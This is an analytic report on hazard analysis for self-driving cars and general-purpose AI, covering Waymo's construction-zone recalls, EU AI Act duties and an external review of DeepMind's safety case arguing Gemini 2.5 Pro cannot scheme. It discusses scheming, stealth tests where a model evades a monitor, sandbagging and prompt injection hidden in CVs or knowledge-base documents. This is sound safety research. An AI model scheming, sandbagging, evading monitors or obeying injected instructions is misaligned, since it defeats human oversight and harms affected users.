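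Whether a scenario counts as known depends on how specifically the developer describes it. Waymo knew that freeways have construction zones, but it could easily have missed a scenario such as a row of cones beside a slow truck, with a gap just wide enough for a car. When Waymo resumed service in June, it was in effect treating freeway construction zones as known and safe enough. The autumn events mean that either the software had not fixed the construction-zone scenarios Waymo knew about or there were others Waymo had not found. A developer could not tell which explanation was right from a hazard log with a single entry for "construction zones".

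### UL 4600: leaving the domain

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. The company should define the vehicle's operating domain and argue that the vehicle will be acceptably safe if it leaves that domain. The argument has to include how the vehicle detects that it has left and what it does next, even if the change is sudden. A company therefore can't dismiss a hazard just because it lies outside the declared conditions.

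Waymo's declaration partly addresses lane closures with its "minimal risk condition", but a car that has not detected a closure will not stop for it. Stopping is also riskier on a freeway than on a city street. A car that stops in an open lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a closed lane may block the crew's vehicles. A safety case would need to compare these dangers and specify where the car should go.

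Under the standard, companies should also keep checking the safety case against operating data. If Waymo's safety case claimed that the cars avoid closed lanes, each of the 24 entries was evidence against that claim, even though nobody was hurt.

### Narrowing the domain after an incident

Taking the cars off freeways was a safety measure that ended their exposure to closed freeway lanes at once, before anyone had found the cause. Waymo could enforce it because it controls where the cars go. The measure was also blunt, since the cars kept running on city streets, where crews close lanes too, though traffic there is usually slower. If Waymo's crash figures also hold on freeways, a passenger who switches to a human driver may face more risk than before. The DMV had reason to give more weight to the safety of construction workers, who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi.

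Narrowing the domain was also an admission, because a manufacturer that files a recall acknowledges a safety defect. Waymo's estimate of 100% left little doubt about the defect's extent. In April the admission was fairly mild, since any analysis of a new service will miss some scenarios. By November it was more serious, because Waymo had studied this particular hazard, changed the software and wrongly judged the cars ready to return.

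Waymo's August statement of its declared domain did not record that the company had twice suspended freeway service that spring. It still included freeways without qualification, in the same words that the DMV had approved in March 2025. It also still included "all rain", although, according to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy for the flood recall was to tighten its weather limits. On 14 August the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, approved the safety plan that went with the enlarged domain (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The DMV's order put the restriction into the permit itself.

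The order remains in force until Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions work, and a few quiet weeks would not be enough. Eight events in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the events were independent and the update of 6 November had achieved nothing, the fleet would still have had about an even chance of going three days without one. Two weeks without an event would be reasonable evidence of some improvement, but evidence of a tenfold improvement would take about 140 days at the same mileage. Because the events tended to come in groups, the chance of a quiet three days is higher than this estimate, and the time needed to show improvement is longer.

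Waymo can gather evidence faster by seeking out closures. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and they could drive to a different closure every night. Waymo would need to include improvised closures as well as planned ones, and record every time a specialist had to take over.

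## General-purpose models: hazard analysis without a fixed use

Waymo left closed lanes out of its declaration but stated what its cars do and where. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly state what its model will do or where. It sells the same model to law firms, schools and hospitals. They choose their uses after the developer has finished its safety tests, so a hazard analyst has almost nothing to start from.

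Safety researchers have proposed two kinds of solution. In use-based analysis, the analyst waits until someone has chosen a use, then looks for hazards in that setting. In capability-based analysis, the analyst looks for harm the model's abilities could lead to, whoever uses it. To compare them, suppose an employment agency pays for access to a general-purpose model and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants.

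### The case for a declared domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed giving general-purpose AI an operational design domain (ODD) like those of automated vehicles. Khlaaf thought most AI audits examined a model's general properties without considering where people would use it. This makes risk assessment "intractable", because each application brings its own risks and there are far too many applications to assess.

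The same error by a general-purpose model can do different harm in different applications. An invented line in a CV summary may lead an employer to hire the wrong person, while one in a medical record may lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. Tests of the model alone can measure how often it invents things, but not the harm that results. To cover every use, an analyst would have to consider every kind of error in every application, including applications nobody has thought of yet.

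Khlaaf also objects to developers who take "safe" to mean that a model does what people intend, since intended behaviour can harm others. For example, an automated car may have a system requirement to get into the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An engineer has to know who else is on the road to write that safety requirement. Similarly, the agency's tool could rank applicants exactly as the recruiters want and still shut out disabled people.

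The paper compares this with type certification in aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf concludes that assessors can evaluate a model for one task without first working out how to evaluate it for all conceivable tasks. This is persuasive for a known use, since the agency and its auditor can start evaluating the model for applicant ranking today. But the developer of a general-purpose model, unlike an aircraft maker, does not know what its product is for. Aircraft engines are a closer comparison, because regulators certify them separately, with declared operating limits that the aircraft's maker has to respect. The comparison is still imperfect because an engine maker knows that the engine will be used on an aircraft.

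### Khlaaf's five categories

The proposed ODD has five categories, each with a list of subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories | Examples | In the agency's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 | Health, law, finance | Opportunity and livelihood |
| Users and agents | 16 | End user, model subject, data labeller | Recruiters, applicants |
| Vector (where in the system a hazard arises or spreads) | 17 | Training data, source code, monitoring | CVs as input data |
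| Protected characteristics | 19 | Race, age, disability, pregnancy | All of them |
| Assets | 7 | Data, computing power, staff | Applicants' personal data |

The list of users and agents includes nine roles for a "human in the loop", such as taking responsibility for a decision or slowing the process down. If the agency declares only that "a recruiter reviews each ranking", an analyst cannot tell which of these roles the recruiter is meant to fill, or whether a glance at the top five names would count as a review.

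Unlike the conditions in a vehicle's ODD, few of these categories are things that a runtime monitor could check. One of Khlaaf's examples is a worker who suffers mental distress from labelling hateful training data, which happens before the product is in use at all. The categories are therefore more useful as prompts for finding hazards than as a boundary. The agency would still have to write its own limits:

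> The tool ranks applicants for warehouse and driving jobs in Ireland, using CVs in English of up to four pages. We have not tested it on CVs in other languages or for jobs that require a professional licence. A recruiter reads every CV in the bottom half of the ranking before rejecting anyone.

### One hazard entry

Khlaaf supplies a template for recording hazards, with one row filled in:

| Field | Entry |
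|---|---|
| Hazard source | Design: model training |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups |
| Trigger | Somebody uses a skin cancer classifier on skin that is not white |
| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Potential effects | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign |
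| Risk index | 2B |
| Mitigation | Blank |
| Risk index after mitigation | Blank |

The "2" in the risk index is the severity, on a scale from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor). Category 2, "critical", includes both discrimination that may cause physical harm and serious errors that affect many people. Category 1 includes death. A missed skin cancer can kill, so there is a good case for rating this hazard 1 instead.

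The "B" stands for a likelihood of "probable", the second highest of five levels. The paper gives no evidence for this rating. In a separate example about biased text, the next level down, "occasional", covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so "probable" presumably means more than 1 in 10. It is unclear whether that is a share of photographs, patients or cancers.

A plausible mitigation would be to add photographs of confirmed cancers on darker skin to the training data, and to show no result for any skin tone on which the classifier has not passed its test. The assessor would then recalculate the index. Suppose likelihood means the share of cancers on darker skin that the classifier misses. By the 3/n rule, the developer could claim "occasional" after 30 such cancers without a miss, but would need 3,000 to claim a lower level. The severity would stay the same, because a missed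 cancer is just as dangerous however rarely it happens.

The severity categories come from a 2022 hazard analysis of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, with Khlaaf as lead author. The analysis adapted a US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, to include the new kinds of harm that language models can cause. It also listed sources of hazards, such as the application, the system design and legal oversight. Khlaaf later judged these too general to help an analyst find hazards systematically, and found it unclear how to apply the method across many applications. The five categories are meant to fix these problems, but every worked example in the 2023 paper has a fixed application, so none tests the method on a model whose customers choose the use.

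### Half a million combinations

Khlaaf tells assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider the hazards that arise from their interaction. If a combination contains one subcategory from each category, the total is

17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 614,992.

At five minutes per combination, covering them all would take one person more than 51,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. Fixing the application reduces the number of combinations to 36,176, which would still take over a year and a half. Adding pairs of protected characteristics, such as age together with disability, would multiply these figures by ten.

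With the application fixed, a sensible assessor could instead go through the other 59 subcategories one at a time in about five hours, then the 1,263 pairs from different categories in under three weeks. This review would miss hazards that require three factors together. For example, an applicant who writes English as a second language might submit a scanned CV, which the tool misreads and puts at the bottom of the list, where the recruiter never looks.

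The number of uses is a bigger obstacle. The taxonomy makes the search manageable for the agency but not for the developer, because one application can cover many uses. "Law", for example, includes both drafting a letter to a landlord and advising a judge on a sentence. Khlaaf requires a separate assessment for each intended use, so a developer whose customers have 10,000 different uses would need 10,000 assessments.

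The taxonomy also gives no likelihoods. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and leaves that problem outside the paper's scope. But the risk index needs a likelihood, so assessors can use the method to find hazards but not to rank them with much confidence.

### Who writes the declaration

If a clinic had built the skin cancer classifier on another organisation's model, neither the clinic nor the model's developer could complete the classifier's row alone. The entry requires knowing which skin tones were in the training data, which the developer would know, and which patients the clinic sees, which the clinic would know. Khlaaf acknowledges that many organisations using AI had no part in developing it, but does not say who should fill in which column.

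The employment agency could fill in the application, the users and the applicants' protected characteristics. It would have to leave much of the vector column blank, unless the developer had described the training data and known weaknesses in a model card or contract. If the developer wrote the whole declaration, it would have to guess how the agency would use the model.

### Linking the developer's analysis to the customer's

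One answer is to divide the work, as *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) does. Upstream work is what the developer does on the model itself, such as capability tests, attempts to break its safeguards, and filters. Downstream work is traditional safety engineering, which examines a product where people use it. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit the force it uses on frail residents, while in a factory the main precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

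McDermid and colleagues suggest linking the two through "deviation classes", general ways in which a model departs from what its makers intended. One is distributional shift, where the inputs differ from the training data. The developer would report such classes, and the customer would work out what each could mean in its own setting. When a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, for example, the engineers would ask which road signs differ, and whether the shared ones have the same meaning and size. The employment agency could ask whether the tool handles German CVs, which often include a photograph and a date of birth.

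To find specific deviations, they propose adapting HAZOP, a method that process industries use to examine flows of liquid or gas with a set of guide words. Applied to the agency's tool, the guide words might produce these hazards:

| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| Omission | The tool leaves a relevant job out of its summary |
| Commission | The tool invents a qualification |
| Too much | The tool gives too much weight to a famous employer |
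| Other than | The tool ranks an applicant using somebody else's CV |

These prompts supply something that Khlaaf's taxonomy lacks. Its categories list people, places and parts of the system, but no types of failure.

The idea is at an early stage, and McDermid and colleagues call it speculative. Engineers can define too much flow in a pipe, but it is much harder to specify what a general-purpose model is deviating from. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that analysts can examine even a simple component separately from its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle only, or in several other arrangements. Covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one car, and a language model has many more uses than a motor. The researchers consider manual analysis unworkable on that scale and call for software tools, perhaps including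 general-purpose AI.

Their most useful contribution for a customer may be the old idea of common-mode failure, in which parts fail together for the same reason, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did. Suppose the agency's tool includes an invented qualification in 1 of every 100 summaries, and the agency adds another model to check them. If the checker misses 1 invention in 20, whatever caused it, errors fall to 1 in 2,000 summaries. If the two models share training data, the checker may miss half of the inventions, which leaves an error in 1 of every 200. The agency cannot discover this overlap from its own product's documentation, because it needs to know which model and data are behind each product.

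The split also helps to interpret upstream test results. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded tens of per cent of the time in some tests, while safety engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a success rate is acceptable depends on the use. In the agency's case, applicants cannot chat with the tool, but they can hide an instruction such as "rank this person first" in white text on a CV.

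### Small domains with external guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assume that nobody can yet give strong assurance for the AI component. They propose surrounding it with simpler systems, called guards, that can block its mistakes. In a car, one guard might be a forward-looking radar that triggers the emergency brake.

A single guard for all conditions tends to step in too often and too crudely. One proposal is to use "micro-ODDs", small sets of circumstances that each have their own guard. In slow traffic, a car's guard could use radar and emergency braking, whereas on a highway it would do better to look further ahead with cameras and reduce speed. A detector identifies the current circumstances and selects the guard. The detector also needs strong assurance, but the proposal's proponents think its task may be simple enough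 to do without AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed micro-ODDs for driving, but the agency could try something similar with its language model tool by splitting it into small tasks and guarding each separately. When the model extracts qualifications from a CV, ordinary software could check that each one appears in the original text. When it ranks applicants, the agency could run the ranking again with the gender changed and compare the results, a check Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for automated decisions in general.

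The detector would be the weak point. Suppose the text search catches 99% of invented qualifications, but the detector sends 5% of extraction tasks to a guard that catches none. Then about 6% of the inventions get through, mostly because of the detector's errors. Identifying a task from free text is also much harder than telling a traffic jam from an open road. The paper describes a model asked to rewrite a passage. A guard may be unable to distinguish a user who is improving their English from one who is disguising plagiarism.

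A narrow function removes some hazards. A medical advice system, for example, never needs to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so its builders can make such queries impossible. For the hazards that remain, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend imagining how someone incompetent or malicious would behave in the same role. The agency could ask what a lazy or prejudiced recruiter would do. They think Microsoft could have used this method to anticipate what happened to Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users and was posting racist messages within a day.

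Guards protect only against hazards that somebody has identified. Changing an applicant's gender would not reveal that the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, which pregnancy often causes. Experience may not reveal the remaining faults either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which two systems both fail seriously about once in a million uses:

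| Number of faults | How often each appears | Share seen after a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 100 million uses | Practically all |
| 100,000 | Once in 100 billion uses | About 1% |

If a general-purpose model resembles the bottom row, its developer could fix every fault found so far and barely reduce the failure rate. The paper therefore recommends that developers provide interfaces that let customers add their own safeguards once they know the setting in which the model will be used.

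### Starting from capabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They divide an AI system into four kinds of "aspect": its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (such as internet access) and the areas of life it can affect. The assessor then works through them:

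1. Choose one aspect, suppose that it is as strong as it could plausibly be in this system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible.
2. Consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want, as well as harm from incompetence.
3. Trace the steps from the aspect to the harm, and also backwards from possible harms to their causes.
4. Assign one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which together give a risk level from 0 to 9.
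5. Record the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result depends on them.

In one example, someone plants a document with hidden instructions in a system's knowledge base, and the system forwards private data to an outsider. An agency that uses a tool to rank job applicants has the same problem if the tool can send email, because an applicant's CV could contain hidden instructions to forward everyone else's. An assessor who considered only the tool's declared purpose of ranking applicants might never think about email.

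Likelihood is where this method goes further than Khlaaf's. Wisakanto and colleagues break each scenario into steps and estimate them separately:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1 gives 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. If the last two values are each ten times too low, the true figure is 0.09, or about 1 in 11. The method therefore uses broad likelihood bands, and when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they keep the highest well-supported estimate. This guards against complacency, but the estimate is still a judgement when nobody has data on how often people misuse the capability. The published workbook was an early version, and testing with users had only begun.

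The authors accept less depth for more breadth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also criticise safety cases because the people who write them may choose a convenient context that is narrower than the system's actual use. This criticism applies to any use-based method, since such a method excludes hazards outside the declared use before anyone has estimated their risk.

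### What each approach finds and misses

The table below applies the four approaches to the agency's tool. The entries are judgements based on how each method works, not test results.

| Hazard | Five categories | Deviation classes | External guards | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks down gaps caused by pregnancy | Likely to find it, since pregnancy is on the list | Find it if the developer has reported a related weakness | Can test for it once somebody suspects it | May find it, but only in general terms |
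| The tool invents a qualification | No direct prompt | Find it under "commission" | Catch most cases | Find it as incompetence |
| A recruiter uses the model to write malware | Likely to miss it, as it is outside the application | The developer finds it upstream | Can block it by restricting the tool to CVs | Find it as competence |
| Forty agencies use the same model and reject the same people | Miss it, because each assessment covers one application | Leave it mostly to a national AI regulator | Miss it | Can find it by tracing effects through society |

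No single party is clearly responsible for the last hazard. One agency using the model may do no more harm than a human recruiter who rejects the same applicant, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if all forty agencies use the same model, they may all reject that applicant. McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators look for such effects across sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing together. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar "correlation" in health care, where several providers adopt similar models that all disadvantage the same group of patients.

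The agency has to base its decision to use the tool mainly on a use-based analysis, because what matters is the error rate among its own applicants. The developer cannot rely on a use-based analysis, because a person who wants malware will ignore the declared purpose. Developers of the most advanced models therefore build their safety cases around dangerous capabilities. The weakest point is the information that passes between the two companies, part of which European law now regulates.

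### Purpose in the EU AI Act

According to the European Parliament's summary, the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, including recruitment.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks of its intended purpose and evaluate the risks that could arise from foreseeable misuse. If a tool ranks job applicants, an obvious misuse is for a busy recruiter to reject the bottom half without reading their applications.

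A company that builds its own recruitment tool on a general-purpose model is the provider of that tool from the start. A company that builds nothing can also take on a provider's duties. Suppose an agency buys an office assistant sold for drafting letters and starts using it to rank applicants. The agency has changed the purpose to a high-risk one, so Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes it the provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists two other ways to become a provider: selling somebody else's system under one's own brand and substantially modifying it.

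The assistant's maker then stops being the provider for that use. It normally still has to cooperate with the agency and supply the information and technical access the agency needs. But the Act lifts this duty if the maker had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which do not depend on any customer's purpose. Article 53 requires it to:

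- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into. The information for customers must include the maximum size of inputs and outputs, one of the few numerical limits the Act asks for, but need not include anything as specific as a list of deviation classes. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against attack,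 assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

### Duties in force in December 2026

In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through Regulation 2026/1744. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, are otherwise unchanged for the eight categories of high-risk use in Annex III.

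| Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement by the EU's AI Office since August 2026; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
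| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

An agency that turns an office assistant into a recruitment tool today therefore has a year before the Act's high-risk duties apply to it, although discrimination and data protection law already do. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provided more time.

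### Drawing the purpose narrowly

If a provider's duties depend on a system's purpose, the provider can try to avoid them by declaring a narrow purpose. For example, the maker of an office assistant could add "not for recruitment decisions" to its terms and then sell the product to two hundred employment agencies.

The EU AI Act limits what a provider can achieve by excluding CV sorting from an assistant's intended purpose. A promotional video of the assistant sorting CVs would undermine the exclusion, because advertising counts towards the intended purpose. If a customer changes the purpose, the duties pass to that customer. A provider can also argue that a system on the Annex III list performs only a narrow or preparatory task and is therefore not high-risk, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A tool that ranks applicants on their work history almost certainly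 profiles them.

These rules answer only part of the objection. The Article 9 duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so a provider whose exclusion is valid does not have that duty, even if it can easily foresee that agencies will ignore the exclusion. The same sentence in the original provider's terms also frees it from having to help the agency that becomes the new provider. The agency would then be responsible for a hazard analysis but lack the facts about training and testing that it needs to complete one.

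An auditor could test the exclusion against actual use, as with Tesla's declared driving conditions. If the maker's records show that 3% of requests contain a CV and an instruction to rank it, the exclusion is not working. The maker could program the assistant to refuse such requests, or accept recruitment as a purpose and analyse the hazards itself.

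## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro: what reviewers could not determine

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use, but it can argue that the model lacks an ability that severe harm would require. Google DeepMind made this argument in May 2025 in its safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, but could not determine which decision, harms, system, users or period DeepMind meant the claim to cover.

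### The claim and its two branches

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the case in a research paper about testing AI models. Proving that a model has the goals its developers intended is very hard, so they assume that it might not and examine whether it could still do severe harm.

The answer depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to pursue a hidden aim without raising suspicion. Situational awareness is the ability of a model to reason about itself and its setting, and to act on that knowledge. DeepMind argued that:

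- to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness;
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

For the first step, DeepMind cited published research, its own threat modelling and a comparison with human employees. For the second, it relied on five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives results for a preview version. In 50 trials, the model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests, and it had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. If each test had 50 trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 6% on the model's success rate for each of those eight awareness tests.

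The logic is valid, but a reader's doubts about the two steps add up:

P(model could cause severe harm) ≤ P(harm does not require both abilities) + the smaller of P(stealth) and P(awareness)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 15% chance that severe harm does not require both stealth and awareness, a 20% chance that the model has the necessary stealth, and a 10% chance that it has the necessary awareness. The reader can conclude only that the chance of severe harm is at most 25%. Better awareness tests could lower the 10%, but further testing of the model would not lower the 15%.

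### How the review worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months altogether. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Bloomfield, had developed with Rushby. To counter confirmation bias, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

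The reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing documents that a safety engineer would expect to receive, such as a model of the system and a list of the ways it could cause harm. They write that if they had been in closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

### Six things DeepMind left open

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had supported a decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they did not know how strict to be. A case used to justify deployment needs stronger evidence than one that only shows what a safety case might look like. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, which suggests that the company relied on it, but its safety framework, published later, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

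The top claim in the argument diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this includes harm from a misaligned model that doesn't try to hide anything, though the paper's text mostly discusses scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that human oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They still could not tell whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from simple mistakes.

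The safety case does not define "severe harm." In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess a claim without a threshold, so they supplied one. Drawing on a New York law and a British government risk scale, they set it at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

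DeepMind did not specify whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the software around it, which can give the model tools, memory of earlier sessions and access to company code. The reviewers' own diagram of a typical deployment has eleven components, including access controls, safety monitors and the people who approve changes. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model itself. A model that fails to work out on its own where it is running could still learn this from its instructions or from notes saved in memory during an earlier session.

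**The environment.** DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment". This could mean one research team, all of Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes Android and Chrome, each with billions of users. An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose each user gives the model 20 tasks a day, and one task in 100 million leads to severe harm:

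| Meaning of "internal deployment" | Tasks per day | Average time between severe harms |
|---|---|---|
| A team of 200 | 4,000 | 68 years |
| 185,000 employees | 3.7 million | 27 days |

The reviewers classified the case as highly critical, partly because the model might reach products used around the world. In other industries, this rating would require the strictest evidence. The reviewers considered exposure substantial even if only Google DeepMind used the model, but a declaration limiting its use to one team with no access to product code might have justified a lower rating.

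DeepMind expected the safety case's conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" of its models within four months, but did not tie this to any measurement. In the model card, it similarly assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests would too. But AI companies are trying to improve models' planning, creativity and understanding of other people's minds, all of which also help a model to scheme. Ordinary product development could therefore make the conclusion false. The four months had long passed when the review appeared in April 2026.

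DeepMind could have settled all six points in a paragraph. The limits here are invented, apart from the reviewers' threshold for severe harm and DeepMind's four months:

> This case supports the decision to let 200 Google DeepMind researchers use Gemini 2.5 Pro, version 03-25, to write experimental code. It covers only scheming that causes severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The system is the model and its coding tool. It has no memory between sessions and cannot reach the internet or the code of any released product. The case expires after four months, or as soon as we change the model, its tools or its users.

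DeepMind could have published this only if it had restricted the model in these ways. An auditor could check the validity conditions in the last sentence against access records without testing the model.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, later adapted the case to a much narrower setting, in which a fictional company wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Because the product was known, they could ask what happens if the company discovers bad code after shipping the robots. They concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model that they could build into their own safety cases, but that developers of frontier models do not currently supply one.

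### One test result and two claims

The reviewers judged each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The same results gave very different support to narrow and broad versions of DeepMind's conclusions:

| Ability | Narrow claim: moderate support | Broad claim: weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably show the behaviours these tests measure | The model lacks the basic awareness that matters in deployment |
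| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | The model lacks the top human-level stealth that matters in deployment |

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model must notice that it cannot finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two each test something different, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests.

The reviewers published no probabilities, because they considered the necessary estimates too subjective, but invented ones show the reasoning. Suppose the model would fail the awareness tests with probability 0.9 if the narrow claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. A reader who starts out undecided should then be 75% confident in the narrow claim:

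0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

The broad claim could be false in many ways that these tests would not reveal. For example, the model might become aware of its situation only after weeks of accumulated notes, whereas each test lasts a single session. Suppose the probability of failing the tests is therefore 0.7 if the broad claim is false. The same reader should then be only 56% confident, which is barely better than before the tests:

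0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56

Most of the useful evidence on stealth came from two of the five tests, in which the model had to cover its tracks or get past a monitor. In another test, the models tested swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth, so the result may be weaker evidence against the safety case than it seems.

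A model might also have an ability and not use it during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind listed this among its doubts. The tests record only what the model did, so they cannot distinguish a model that was unaware of its situation from one that was aware but did not act on it. The reviewers note that safety engineers often want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure.

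### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's claim that a scheming model needs exceptional stealth depends on the premise that humans "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short argument by analogy. According to DeepMind, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

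Barrett and colleagues offered two main counterexamples:

| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A faulty update to security software | A faulty release of trading software |
| Immediate effect | 8.5 million Windows computers disrupted | More than four million orders sent to the market in 45 minutes |
| Loss | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | More than $460 million |

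Nobody at either company needed to deceive anyone. Somebody made a change through a privileged route, and the usual checks failed to stop it.

Knight Capital's loss was not severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's outage exceeds the threshold, but under the other DeepMind paper's description, it is debatable whether a computer outage "significantly harmed humanity". DeepMind and its reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about CrowdStrike and still disagree about whether it refutes the premise.

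A defender of the case could also object that both incidents were accidents, whereas the case is about sabotage, but this objection is only partly convincing. Reviewers who let through an accidental harmful change might also let through a deliberate one that looks like an accident. But a saboteur needs situational awareness to know which change would do enough damage and still pass the checks. The CrowdStrike example therefore weakens the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth more than the claim that it requires situational awareness.

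AI systems also differ from employees in ways that make oversight harder. They can act faster and produce more code than people can review, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. DeepMind acknowledged several of these differences but did not show that its oversight could handle them.

### The case for DeepMind

DeepMind published more than most developers do. The reviewers called the argument unusually explicit and commended the company for making its tests public. DeepMind had already raised 10 of the 20 specific doubts in the reviewers' list of logical weaknesses. In the Nimrod handover, by contrast, BAE Systems let its customer believe that the work was complete.

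The reviewers also applied a demanding standard by judging the case as support for a deployment decision, although it may have been a research exercise. A research paper does not need an expiry date or a list of authorised users, and it can reasonably present an incomplete argument so that others can improve it. The reviewers accepted that the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they worried that their criticism might discourage other companies from publishing. They argued that DeepMind had not justified its strong conclusion, but did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

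The stricter standard seems justified given how DeepMind used the case. The company cited it in a product's model card, where a reader would naturally take it as a reason to think the product safe. If DeepMind had instead written "We did not use this case to decide whether to deploy the model", most of the criticism about missing documents would have been irrelevant.

A company should not publish details of its monitoring that would help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state that withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

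### METR's reviews of Anthropic

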